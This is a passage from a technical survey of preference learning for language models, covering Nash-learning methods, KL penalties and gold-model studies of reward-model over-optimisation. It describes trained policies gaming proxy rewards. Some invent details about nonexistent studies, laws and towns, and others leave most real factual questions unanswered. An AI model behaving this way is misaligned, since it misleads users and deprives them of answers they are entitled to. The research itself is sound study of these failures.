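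A last-iterate guarantee rules this out. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) defines it as a guarantee that the strategies the players actually use approach equilibrium and stay near it. One way to get this guarantee is to add a penalty to the game. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gets it without a penalty by using a variant of multiplicative weights, but the proof requires a Nash policy that gives every possible answer some probability. This condition is hard for a language model to meet because many of its possible answers are gibberish that loses to almost anything.

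*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap between theory and practice in Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a related self-play method. The theoretical version guarantees that the average policy converges and that each exact update beats the previous policy. Neither guarantee carries over to the practical version, because it trains with a DPO loss on selected pairs and keeps a single checkpoint.

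### A wrong preference model gives a wrong equilibrium

Even a perfect guarantee would hold only relative to the preference model in use. Zeng and colleagues describe Nash learning as first fitting a preference model to human comparisons and then looking for that model's Nash policy. If the model mispredicts what people prefer, training can find exactly that policy and the policy can still be bad.

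Suppose answers A and B are equally good and C is padded. The preference model gives C a 60% chance of beating either A or B, but people choose C over either one only 30% of the time. The starting policy produces A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time.

Under the preference model, C's win rate against any opponent is 10 percentage points higher than A's or B's. With η = 10, each update therefore multiplies the odds of C by e^(10 × 0.1) = e, or about 2.7.

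| Updates | Share of C | Win rate over the start, preference model | Win rate over the start, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 23% | 51% | 47% |
| 2 | 45% | 54% | 43% |
| 3 | 69% | 56% | 38% |

These are the exact updates. SPPO's substitute for log Z_t changes them a little. Its first-round targets are 24.6% for C and 40.7% each for A and B, which add up to 106%.

The preference model also scores each policy above the one before it, so the guarantee of improvement holds in every round. But people would choose the newer policy over the previous one only 47%, 46% and 45% of the time. If the updates continue, the policy ends up always giving C. That is the Nash policy of the preference model, but no Nash policy of people's preferences ever gives C.

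The fault is hard to notice at the start because only 18% of pairs drawn from the starting policy compare C with another answer, and the preference model is right about all the rest. After three updates, 43% of pairs compare C with another answer, although the policy is only 1.0 nat from where it began.

### Penalties that keep the policy near its start

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty to the game for the same reason as in RLHF, to keep answers close to the preference model's training data. Each player pays for moving away from the reference policy, so the first player's payoff becomes

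P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

where τ is the weight of the penalty. This regularised game has exactly one Nash policy. It gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ), up to a constant.

If the padded-answer example uses the starting policy as the reference and τ = 0.1, the odds of C settle at e^(0.1/0.1) = e times their starting value, giving C a share of about 23%. People would then choose the trained policy over the starting one 47% of the time, compared with 38% after three updates without the penalty. The penalty limits the damage but contains no information that C is worse. With τ = 0.01, C's share would exceed 99.9%.

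To find this policy, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD. In each round, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).

The multiplicative-weights update then starts from the blend and uses win rates against it:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix)).

With η = 5 and τ = 0.1 in the example, the share of C rises from 10% to 15%, 19% and 21%, and approaches 23%. The last policy converges, so the earlier ones don't need to be stored. Munos and colleagues proved that, with a step size that shrinks over time, its KL distance from the Nash policy after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). For τ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.1 nats only after about 8,000 updates. A lighter penalty (smaller τ) therefore weakens the guarantee as well as allowing more drift.

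Munos and colleagues also tested a neural-network version of Nash-MD on summarisation, with another language model as judge. Playing against a blend of the current and reference policies, with 12.5% to 37.5% weight on the reference, worked better than playing against either policy alone. One policy trained this way beat an ordinary RLHF policy in 60% of comparisons. However, the RLHF policy was trained against a reward model and the Nash-MD policy against a pairwise preference model, so, as they acknowledge, it is hard to tell whether the game or the preference model made the difference.

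SPPO has no penalty of this kind. Its loss compares the new policy with the previous round's policy, so small steps can add up to a large move away from the start. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, warn that this is risky with a model such as PairRM, which may be wrong about unfamiliar answers, partly because 0.4 billion parameters limit what it can represent. Their loss adds a term to SPPO's:

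L_RSPO = L_SPPO + λ · R(π_θ, π_ref).

R can be any of several measures of distance from the reference policy, and λ sets its weight. One choice is the usual KL divergence, called reverse KL here, which penalises answers the reference policy would rarely give. Forward KL swaps the two policies, so it penalises the new policy for dropping answers the reference policy often gives. Nash-MD's blending works only with reverse KL.

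Tang and colleagues proved that the last policy converges to the Nash policy of the regularised game if R is sufficiently convex, the step size is no larger than the penalty weight, and the training answers come from the current policy. Forward KL does not meet the convexity condition, and they think this is why win rates fell as they strengthened that penalty. Yet their best policy trained from Mistral-7B used a mixture of forward and reverse KL, and it had a higher length-controlled win rate than SPPO's. The theorem's conditions are therefore a poor guide to which penalty works best.

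### How much error the equilibrium can tolerate

If a preference model's probability is within δ of people's for every pair of answers, then no policy can beat the model's Nash policy more than ½ + δ of the time according to people, because none beats it more than half the time according to the model. In the padded-answer example δ is 0.3, so the limit is 80%, and people actually choose A over C 70% of the time.

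Developers can't check every pair, though. They measure average error on sampled answers, and a low average can hide a large error on a rare answer. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, worked out what average error does guarantee, for methods that leave the policy's weights alone. Their counterpart to best-of-n draws N answers from the reference policy, has the preference model compare every pair, and calculates the Nash policy over those N answers. With enough answers, its duality gap under people's true preferences satisfies

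gap ≤ 3 · ε · C.

Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the preference model's probabilities on pairs from the reference policy. The coverage term C is 1 divided by the probability of the reference policy's rarest answer. If ε is 0.01 and C is 10, the gap is at most 0.3, so no opponent wins more than 65% of the time. In the padded-answer example, ε is 0.127 and C is 10, so the bound is 3.8, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1.

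Hosseini and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this scaling in the worst case. Suppose the preference model puts one answer slightly ahead of the rest. People may agree, or they may slightly prefer a second answer that the model ranks lower. The method uses the same preference model in both cases, so it must do badly in at least one. A larger preference model could reduce ε, but C depends on the reference policy. A language model gives its rarest answers tiny probabilities, so C is very large and the bound guarantees little in practice.

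For methods that use a reward model, the corresponding bound grows only with the square root of coverage and depends only on the comparison policy's coverage. By this measure, poor coverage does more harm when preferences can take any form than when they can be represented by a score.

A small error in the estimated preferences can also change the Nash policy sharply, which Ahmed and colleagues call the fragile consensus problem. Suppose a preference model estimates that the first of three answers beats the second 53% of the time, the second beats the third 80% of the time, and the third beats the first 80% of the time. The Nash policy then gives them about 48%, 48% and 5% of the time. If the true figure for the first pair is 47%, the second answer beats both others and the true Nash policy always gives it. The error has little effect on win rate, though, because the original mixture loses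 to the second answer only 53% of the time.

Their remedy is to train the policy for the worst case over all preference models within a chosen distance of the fitted one. In 60 artificial games of this fragile kind, this closed 91–97% of the gap between the ordinary Nash policy's worst-case result and the best possible one when training and testing used the same distance. Policies trained to withstand large errors did worse than the ordinary Nash policy when the errors were small.

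### More capacity from the output form

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built a general preference model that turns each answer into a vector and compares answers through their vectors. With two-dimensional vectors v = (v₁, v₂) and w = (w₁, w₂), the log-odds that the first answer wins are

s = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the preference score, so the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A always add up to 1. Models that take both answers as a single input often break this rule, because their output depends on the order of the answers.

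If every answer's vector is (r, 1), then s is the difference between the two values of r, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If three vectors of length 1 point in directions 120 degrees apart, s is 0.87 for each step round the circle, and every answer beats the next 70% of the time. For vectors with more dimensions, s is a sum of several such two-dimensional terms, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with enough dimensions, the vectors can reproduce any pattern of pairwise preferences among a finite set of answers. Comparing sixteen answers requires only sixteen runs of the network, as with a reward model.

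They tested the design on four sets of comparisons built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on several criteria. Each set formed a cycle, such as honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. The vector model and the reward model started from the same 2-billion-parameter language model. The vector model ranked 100% of test pairs correctly on every set, while the reward model ranked between 50% and 63% correctly. Because the reward model gives each answer a single score, it can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so it was close to its ceiling of 67% on three of the sets.

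The test pairs were different comparisons from the training pairs but came from the same dataset. The result shows that the vector model can represent cycles, but it is weak evidence that the model would recognise them among new answers. On RewardBench, which was not designed to contain cycles, the best vector model with 2 billion parameters scored 82.3, against 74.9 for the reward model of the same size. With 8 billion parameters the gap was smaller, at 91.9 against 90.6.

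A richer output form would not fix the padded-answer example, because a single score per answer can already represent both the preference model's probabilities and people's. The model's error is that it ranks C first instead of last.

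## Experiments with a gold model: reward models that output a score

Finding the turning points of preference models of many sizes would take a great many human labels. Gao and colleagues avoided the need for these by using a large reward model in place of the labellers. The answer that this gold model scores higher counts as better, so true quality is almost as easy to measure as the proxy score.

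### How the experiment works

A policy generates pairs of answers, and the gold model labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers train smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels. They then optimise a policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and score the resulting answers with the gold model. These scores play no part in the optimisation.

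In Gao's experiments, the gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs, with 90,000 used to train the proxies and 10,000 to test them. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy usually had 1.2 billion. All these models belonged to the GPT-3 family. The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

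One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that best-of-n selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| n | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
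| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Gold scores for a single prompt fluctuate like this, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The example also shows a weakness of the design. The pothole counts as an improvement because the gold model scored it higher, even though the usual answer to the riddle is a sponge.

In an online discussion of the paper, Gao, posting as leogao, listed three gaps between what people want and what a policy learns. The labels may not reflect what people want, the reward model may not capture the labels, and the reward model may be less reliable on answers unlike its training data. The experiment measures the second and third gaps but not the first, which may well be the hardest to close. It also leaves out disagreement between labellers, because Gao's gold model always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred.

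The gold model and the proxy can also share errors. If pretraining causes both to score fluent nonsense too highly, a policy that produces it will appear to improve. Gao and colleagues list such correlations among the reasons their results might not carry over to human preferences. Shared errors could also exaggerate the benefit of size, since a 3-billion-parameter proxy's scores may be closer to those of a 6-billion-parameter gold model from the same family than to human judgements.

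Later experiments partly address this. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama, with proxies from the Qwen family. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, averaged the scores of two 8-billion-parameter gold models from different families. They checked the average against two judges from another family, which agreed with it on 85% and 86% of pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes using an 8-billion-parameter gold model for the smaller proxies and GPT-4.1 Nano for those with about 3 billion parameters, on the grounds that a gold model has to be stronger than the proxy.

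### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, which starts at zero. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve to the data, and this β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes the curve bend down sooner.

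The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d* = α/(2β), with R* = α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d* = α/β − 1, and therefore

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with R* = βd*.

The coefficients in the following table are invented, to show what halving β does.

| Method | α | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak |
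|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.25 | 20 | 403 | 5.0 |

With best-of-n, halving β doubles both the peak gold score and the distance d at which it occurs, which quadruples the KL divergence there. In this example, the peak moves from about n = 1,400 to about n = 200 billion, far more samples than anyone would draw. The effect is much larger with reinforcement learning because β appears inside an exponential. Reducing β from 0.5 to 0.45 moves the peak from 7.4 to 11.5 nats, so a small error in the fitted coefficient makes the predicted peak unreliable.

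Beyond the peak, quality under best-of-n falls back to its starting level at twice the peak's distance, or four times its KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, this happens at e (about 2.7) times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They found the reinforcement-learning formula by trying several candidates. It can't be right close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, but an alternative with a finite slope made worse predictions at larger distances.

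They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, although it rose roughly in a straight line with d. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of d. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

### What a larger proxy changed

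With the policy and the data fixed, larger proxies led to higher gold scores. For both methods, each tenfold increase in the proxy's parameters lowered β by roughly the same amount. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because β would eventually become negative and over-optimisation would disappear, even though the proxy had learned from a limited set of labels.

For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy, so in their formula size affects the predicted gold score only through β. At 1 nat, d is 1 and log d is 0, so the predicted score is α for every proxy, and a developer who stopped training there would gain nothing from a larger reward model. At 9 nats, d is 3, and halving β in the invented example above raises the gold score from 1.4 to 2.2.

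Gao and colleagues attribute β to extremal Goodhart effects and relate α to noise. If the proxy score rises linearly with d, the difference between its slope and α would be the part of the proxy gain lost to noise. A reader questioned whether noise and extremal effects can be separated so neatly. In reply, leogao said that at least some of the noise can be, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

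A larger proxy may resist over-optimisation only because it predicts better. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, even if one was large and trained on little data and the other was small and trained on a lot. Their best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this. If it holds, a developer could get the same robustness by collecting more labels instead of training a larger reward model.

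### How much preference data a proxy needs

In experiments with a 12-million-parameter proxy, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients varied less regularly with data than with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Larger proxies improved faster above this threshold but did not need much less data to reach it. Gao and colleagues mention that some of their other internal results contradict this last finding, so it may be specific to their set-up.

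Repeating the same data did not help. A proxy that always predicts 50% has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons the loss was 0.686, and after four passes it was 0.684. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655, and the gold scores after optimisation also improved substantially.

Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of the amount of data with more recent models. Their theoretical bound grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and they tested whether real gains grow the same way. Their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt and up to 300,000 comparisons in total.

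They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. They recorded the gain over a single random answer at the value of n with the highest average gold score. They then fitted a + b√(log M) to the gains from ten values of M between 600 and 300,000, and compared this with fits that used log M, √M or M instead.

For the smallest proxy, the √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the gains, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The gain therefore grows very slowly with data. On the fitted √(log M) curve, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons adds slightly more than going from 30,000 to 300,000.

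The experiment can't clearly distinguish √(log M) from log M, because over this range two such curves with the same endpoints differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. When Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy, which changed about a third of them, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, at 95.4% against 95.1%. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted better than all three alternatives, and the differences were statistically significant.

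These close fits also make a long flat stretch below 2,000 comparisons unlikely, which suggests that Gao's threshold may not apply to newer pretrained models.

The proxy's size had little effect on the shape of the curve. With noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 98.9% of the variation in the gains for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2% for the 4-billion-parameter one. These percentages measure only how closely the gains follow the curve, so they don't show how much quality a larger proxy adds.

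The results held for a second method, exponential tilting, which gives each of the 8,192 answers a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. This imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Both methods choose only among answers that the reference policy wrote, so neither shows what happens when training changes the policy. The gold model also determined the best value of n, so a developer without one might choose an n that is too small or too large and gain less.

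Wang and colleagues measured how much of the proxy gain was false. They put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and calculated

unsupported share = 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain).

An unsupported share of 0% means the gold score rose as much as the proxy score, and a share above 100% means the gold score fell. In best-of-64 sampling, the average unsupported share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 pairs and 17% for 80,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues call this an effect of the proxy's capacity, but they varied the amount of training data, not the size of the model.

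These experiments suggest that pretraining can replace some preference data. With 20,000 training pairs, a proxy built on Qwen3-1.7B ranked 86.6% of test pairs correctly, while proxies built on two models with about 1 billion parameters ranked 79.7% and 78.6% correctly. The Qwen proxy needed only 3,000 pairs to match them. It was somewhat larger and also pretrained differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from size.

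### The size of the policy

Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, first with a 12-million-parameter proxy and then with a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both policies.

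Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and later evidence suggests that larger policies peak earlier. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that, with a judge that reasons before its verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around training step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320. Policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the recorded run. These results are in training steps and Gao's are in KL divergence, so they don't directly contradict each other. A larger policy could peak after fewer steps but at the same KL divergence from its starting point.

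### KL penalties and quality that levels off

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement-learning runs. They also tried several penalties, with a policy and proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but stopping an unpenalised run at the same distance gave the same gold score.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance. A reader of the paper pointed out that the penalised and unpenalised policies must therefore have differed, even though the gold model scored them equally. Gao guessed that the penalised policies exploited the proxy in additional ways because they needed more steps to reach the same distance. Gao was less confident in this finding than in the rest of the paper because it did not replicate under some other training settings.

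Wang and colleagues trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps with a small KL penalty. Quality levelled off in the main runs, where the gold score ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising. The unsupported share of the proxy gain grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

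Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty. A single run with a weaker penalty ended 0.067 below its peak, while runs with stronger penalties fell by at most 0.007. This is compatible with Gao's result, because a penalty that holds the policy near the peak prevents a decline, just as stopping the run there would.

Policies can develop specific failures even when their average gold score is stable. Wang and colleagues compared two proxies, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, that each ranked 79.8% of test pairs correctly. They asked the trained policies about studies, laws and towns that did not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details 97–100% of the time, up from 83–95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did this less often, but they also stopped answering many real factual questions. One policy left 67% of these real questions unanswered,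 up from 10% before training, and the other left 98% unanswered, up from 21%.

Neither proxy could distinguish factually correct answers from incorrect ones. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident detail, and the Llama proxy gave them to answers that explained how to look something up. Each policy learned the behaviour its proxy rewarded, so two preference models with the same static accuracy produced policies with nearly opposite faults.

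### Over-optimisation in DPO

In DPO the policy is also the preference model, with reward β log(π/π_ref), where β is now the weight of the KL penalty. An experiment therefore can't vary the sizes of the policy and the preference model separately.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for over-optimisation in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 92,000 human comparisons of summaries, using seven penalty weights and three losses: DPO; IPO, which trains the reward gap between two answers towards a fixed target; and SLiC, which ignores a pair once the gap is large enough. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' summaries with those in the dataset.

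This differs from a gold-model experiment because people supplied the training labels and GPT-4 Turbo only measured the results. A fall in the win rate could therefore partly reflect disagreement between GPT-4 Turbo and the labellers.

All three losses produced the familiar hump, with win rates rising and then falling as the policies moved further from the reference policy. With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so these data don't favour either of Gao's formulas.

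Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many different policies can minimise the loss. Suppose the data contain one comparison that favours A over B and another that favours B over A, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. The DPO loss is lowest when the new policy also makes them equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% achieves this, but so does one that gives each 1% and the other 98% to C, an answer that appears in no comparison. In a toy environment with one recorded preference, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

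*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* used a gold model both to label the training pairs and to grade a 3-billion-parameter policy. With a weak penalty, DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. Only one of the earlier remedies tested in the same way prevented this. Because the same gold model did the labelling and the grading, disagreement between labeller and judge can't explain the decline.

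In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, larger models over-optimised less. With the same penalty weights, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference policy and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. In Gao's experiments, the size of the policy had almost no effect when the proxy stayed the same, so the benefit here may come from a better implicit reward model. But the larger models were also better language models to begin with, which could have improved their summaries.

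The smallest model also relied most on length. Rafailov and colleagues had each trained model write summaries and tested how well the length of a summary predicted its implicit reward. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. It also explained more when the policy had stayed closer to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model relies on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or little freedom to move away from the reference policy.

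The 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate still rose and then fell when its training included a length correction to discourage long summaries, so length was only one of the features that the policy exploited.

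## Experiments with a gold model: judges that output text

An answer-only judge writes just its verdict, such as "A" or "B". Developers can give a generative judge more capacity without adding parameters by letting it reason before its verdict, so that it can build on its earlier steps. They can also sample several verdicts and take the majority.

### What reasoning adds on test sets

Much of the work on reasoning judges measures only their accuracy on fixed benchmarks, without training a policy. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges of 8 and 70 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. On Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that combines human votes with questions that have a correct answer, the smaller judge scored 59.8% and the larger one 69.6%. Taking the majority of 32 verdicts raised these scores to 61.3% and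 70.4%, so 32 times the computation improved the smaller judge by 1.5 points, compared with 9.8 points from using about nine times as many parameters. The larger judge was also more consistent on the questions with a correct answer, where swapping the order of two answers changed its verdict 22% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller judge.

Voting helped DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters, somewhat more. Whitehouse and colleagues list its score on the same benchmark as 62.2% without voting and 65.2% when a second model guided the vote among 32 verdicts.

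*RM-R1* (2025) reports steady gains from both size and reasoning. Judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters averaged 73.9, 77.8 and 81.2 over three benchmarks, and a 14-billion-parameter judge improved as its reasoning limit rose from 512 to 8,192 tokens. An answer-only judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data as the reasoning judge of that size, averaged 77.4.

The benefit of reasoning before answering depends on the kind of question. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares reasoning and answer-only judges trained on the same data. On RewardBench's reasoning questions (mathematics and code), reasoning before answering raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter judge from 79.5% to 90.0%. On safety questions, it lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 80.7%. With 32 billion parameters, the overall difference was less than one point, because a large gain on the reasoning questions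 came with a loss on difficult chat questions.

### A judge-size experiment in creative writing

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a gold model to study how well judges that output text train policies to write short stories, a task where no program can check the answer. The gold model was an answer-only judge with 32 billion parameters. It learned from 21,000 pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

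The gold model then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers used these labels to train proxies with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, they trained an answer-only judge to copy the gold model's verdicts. They trained a reasoning judge with GRPO, rewarding it whenever its reasoning ended in the gold model's verdict.

Finally, the researchers trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO, mostly for about 460 steps. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the proxy compared them in both orders. The researchers dropped any pair whose two verdicts cancelled out. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

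They rated snapshots of each policy on the Elo scale used in chess, based on the gold model's comparisons. This is the Bradley–Terry model in different units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

A lead of 100 points means a 64% win rate, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The table gives the average rating of each run's five best snapshots.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
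|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1,467 | ≈1,326 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1,645 | 1,402 |

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the size of answer-only judges kept improving results up to 14 billion parameters, more than three times the policy's size. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

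Raychev and colleagues fitted the ratings of all 16 runs to the logarithms of policy size and judge size. With answer-only judges, doubling the judge's size added 136 points to the policy's rating, which corresponds to a 69% win rate over the policy trained with the smaller judge. Doubling the policy's size added 176 points. With reasoning judges, doubling the judge's size added 116 points and doubling the policy's size added 119.

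The fit explains 95% of the variation, but it uses six coefficients for 16 runs and averages out uneven gains between judge sizes. Going from a 4- to a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge added 163 points, only about 90 per doubling, so the gains must have been larger among the smaller judges.

A developer can also choose whether to make the judge or the policy larger. A 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 4-billion-parameter policy reached 1,630, and a 4-billion-parameter one with an 8-billion-parameter policy reached 1,645. The 15-point gap means a win rate of 52%, which is too small a difference to rank the two from single runs. The larger judge takes more compute during training, while the larger policy takes more every time someone uses it. If the two models are limited to 12 billion parameters in total, the better split depends on the type of judge. With answer-only judges,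 the larger policy and smaller judge did better, by 1,645 to 1,513. With reasoning judges, the larger judge and smaller policy did better, by 1,488 to 1,402.

### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. Yet policies trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average advantage over all eight was 126 points. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, which peaked at 1,048 with a reasoning judge and 1,013 with an answer-only one.

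When Raychev and colleagues resampled the recorded comparisons, the 95% interval for the gap was entirely above zero in five of the eight settings. These intervals capture only noise in the ratings, not variation between training runs, because each setting had one run per judge.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a reasoning judge of the same size peaked around step 320. Over the next 140 steps, its proxy rating rose by 163 points while its gold rating fell by 301. Its gold rating was then 41 points below that of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge, which had not been trained on the gold model's labels and matched them only about 60% of the time.

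The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked much sooner with a reasoning judge, near step 130, but the peak was higher. A reasoning judge was therefore still the better choice for a developer who could stop training in time.

Runs with answer-only judges may not have reached the highest gold ratings they could. In a separate set of runs, Raychev and colleagues weakened the DPO penalty from β = 0.1 to β = 0.002, and the peak gold rating rose from roughly 360 to 1,120. This suggests that the penalty limited these policies more than the judge's errors did.

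A judge can also become a worse training signal as its accuracy improves. One 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% after 300 steps, but training with the 250-step version produced the better policy.

Part of the explanation may be that a static test counts every error equally and DPO does not. For a pair of answers, let Δ be the policy's log-probability for the one the gold model prefers minus that for the other, both measured relative to the reference policy. The loss is −log σ(βΔ) if the proxy judges the pair correctly and −log σ(−βΔ) if it does not. The gradients of these losses differ by β∇Δ, which varies from pair to pair, so two judges with the same error rate can change the policy differently if they make their errors on different pairs. The training pairs also come from a changing policy, whereas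 the static test contained only human-written stories.

Raychev and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a judge rewarded only for correct verdicts may learn reasoning that works on human stories but fails on the policy's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gives this idea some support. Judges rewarded only for their verdicts did not learn to recognise correct code reliably, while judges also rewarded for sound reasoning learned to check the code's logic. It is unknown whether the same holds for stories.

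### How much the gold judge can settle

The answer-only judges learned by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so either the reasoning or the training method could explain the result.

The gold model is also an answer-only judge from the same family as the proxies. If answer-only judges share preferences that human readers don't, policies trained against the proxies will get high gold ratings whether or not human readers like their stories. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that, on unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges drift back towards the preferences of the models they started from. Comparing the gold model with its own starting model on the policies' stories would test this, but nobody has done so.

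They also ran a small audit in which a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared stories from the best snapshots in two settings. It preferred those from the answer-only runs in 42 of 80 pairs, which is too close to half to show which type of judge is better. The gold ratings imply a much clearer win. The peak gaps in the two settings were 135 and 269 points, which correspond to win rates of about 69% and 83%, or 60 wins in 80 pairs. The 95% interval for the win rate under the Qwen3 judge is 42% to 63%, below both of those rates. Some of the shortfall may come from noise, since this judge gave only one verdict per pair, and it also used different criteria. Even so, the audit makes it likely that part of the answer-only advantage is specific to the gold model.

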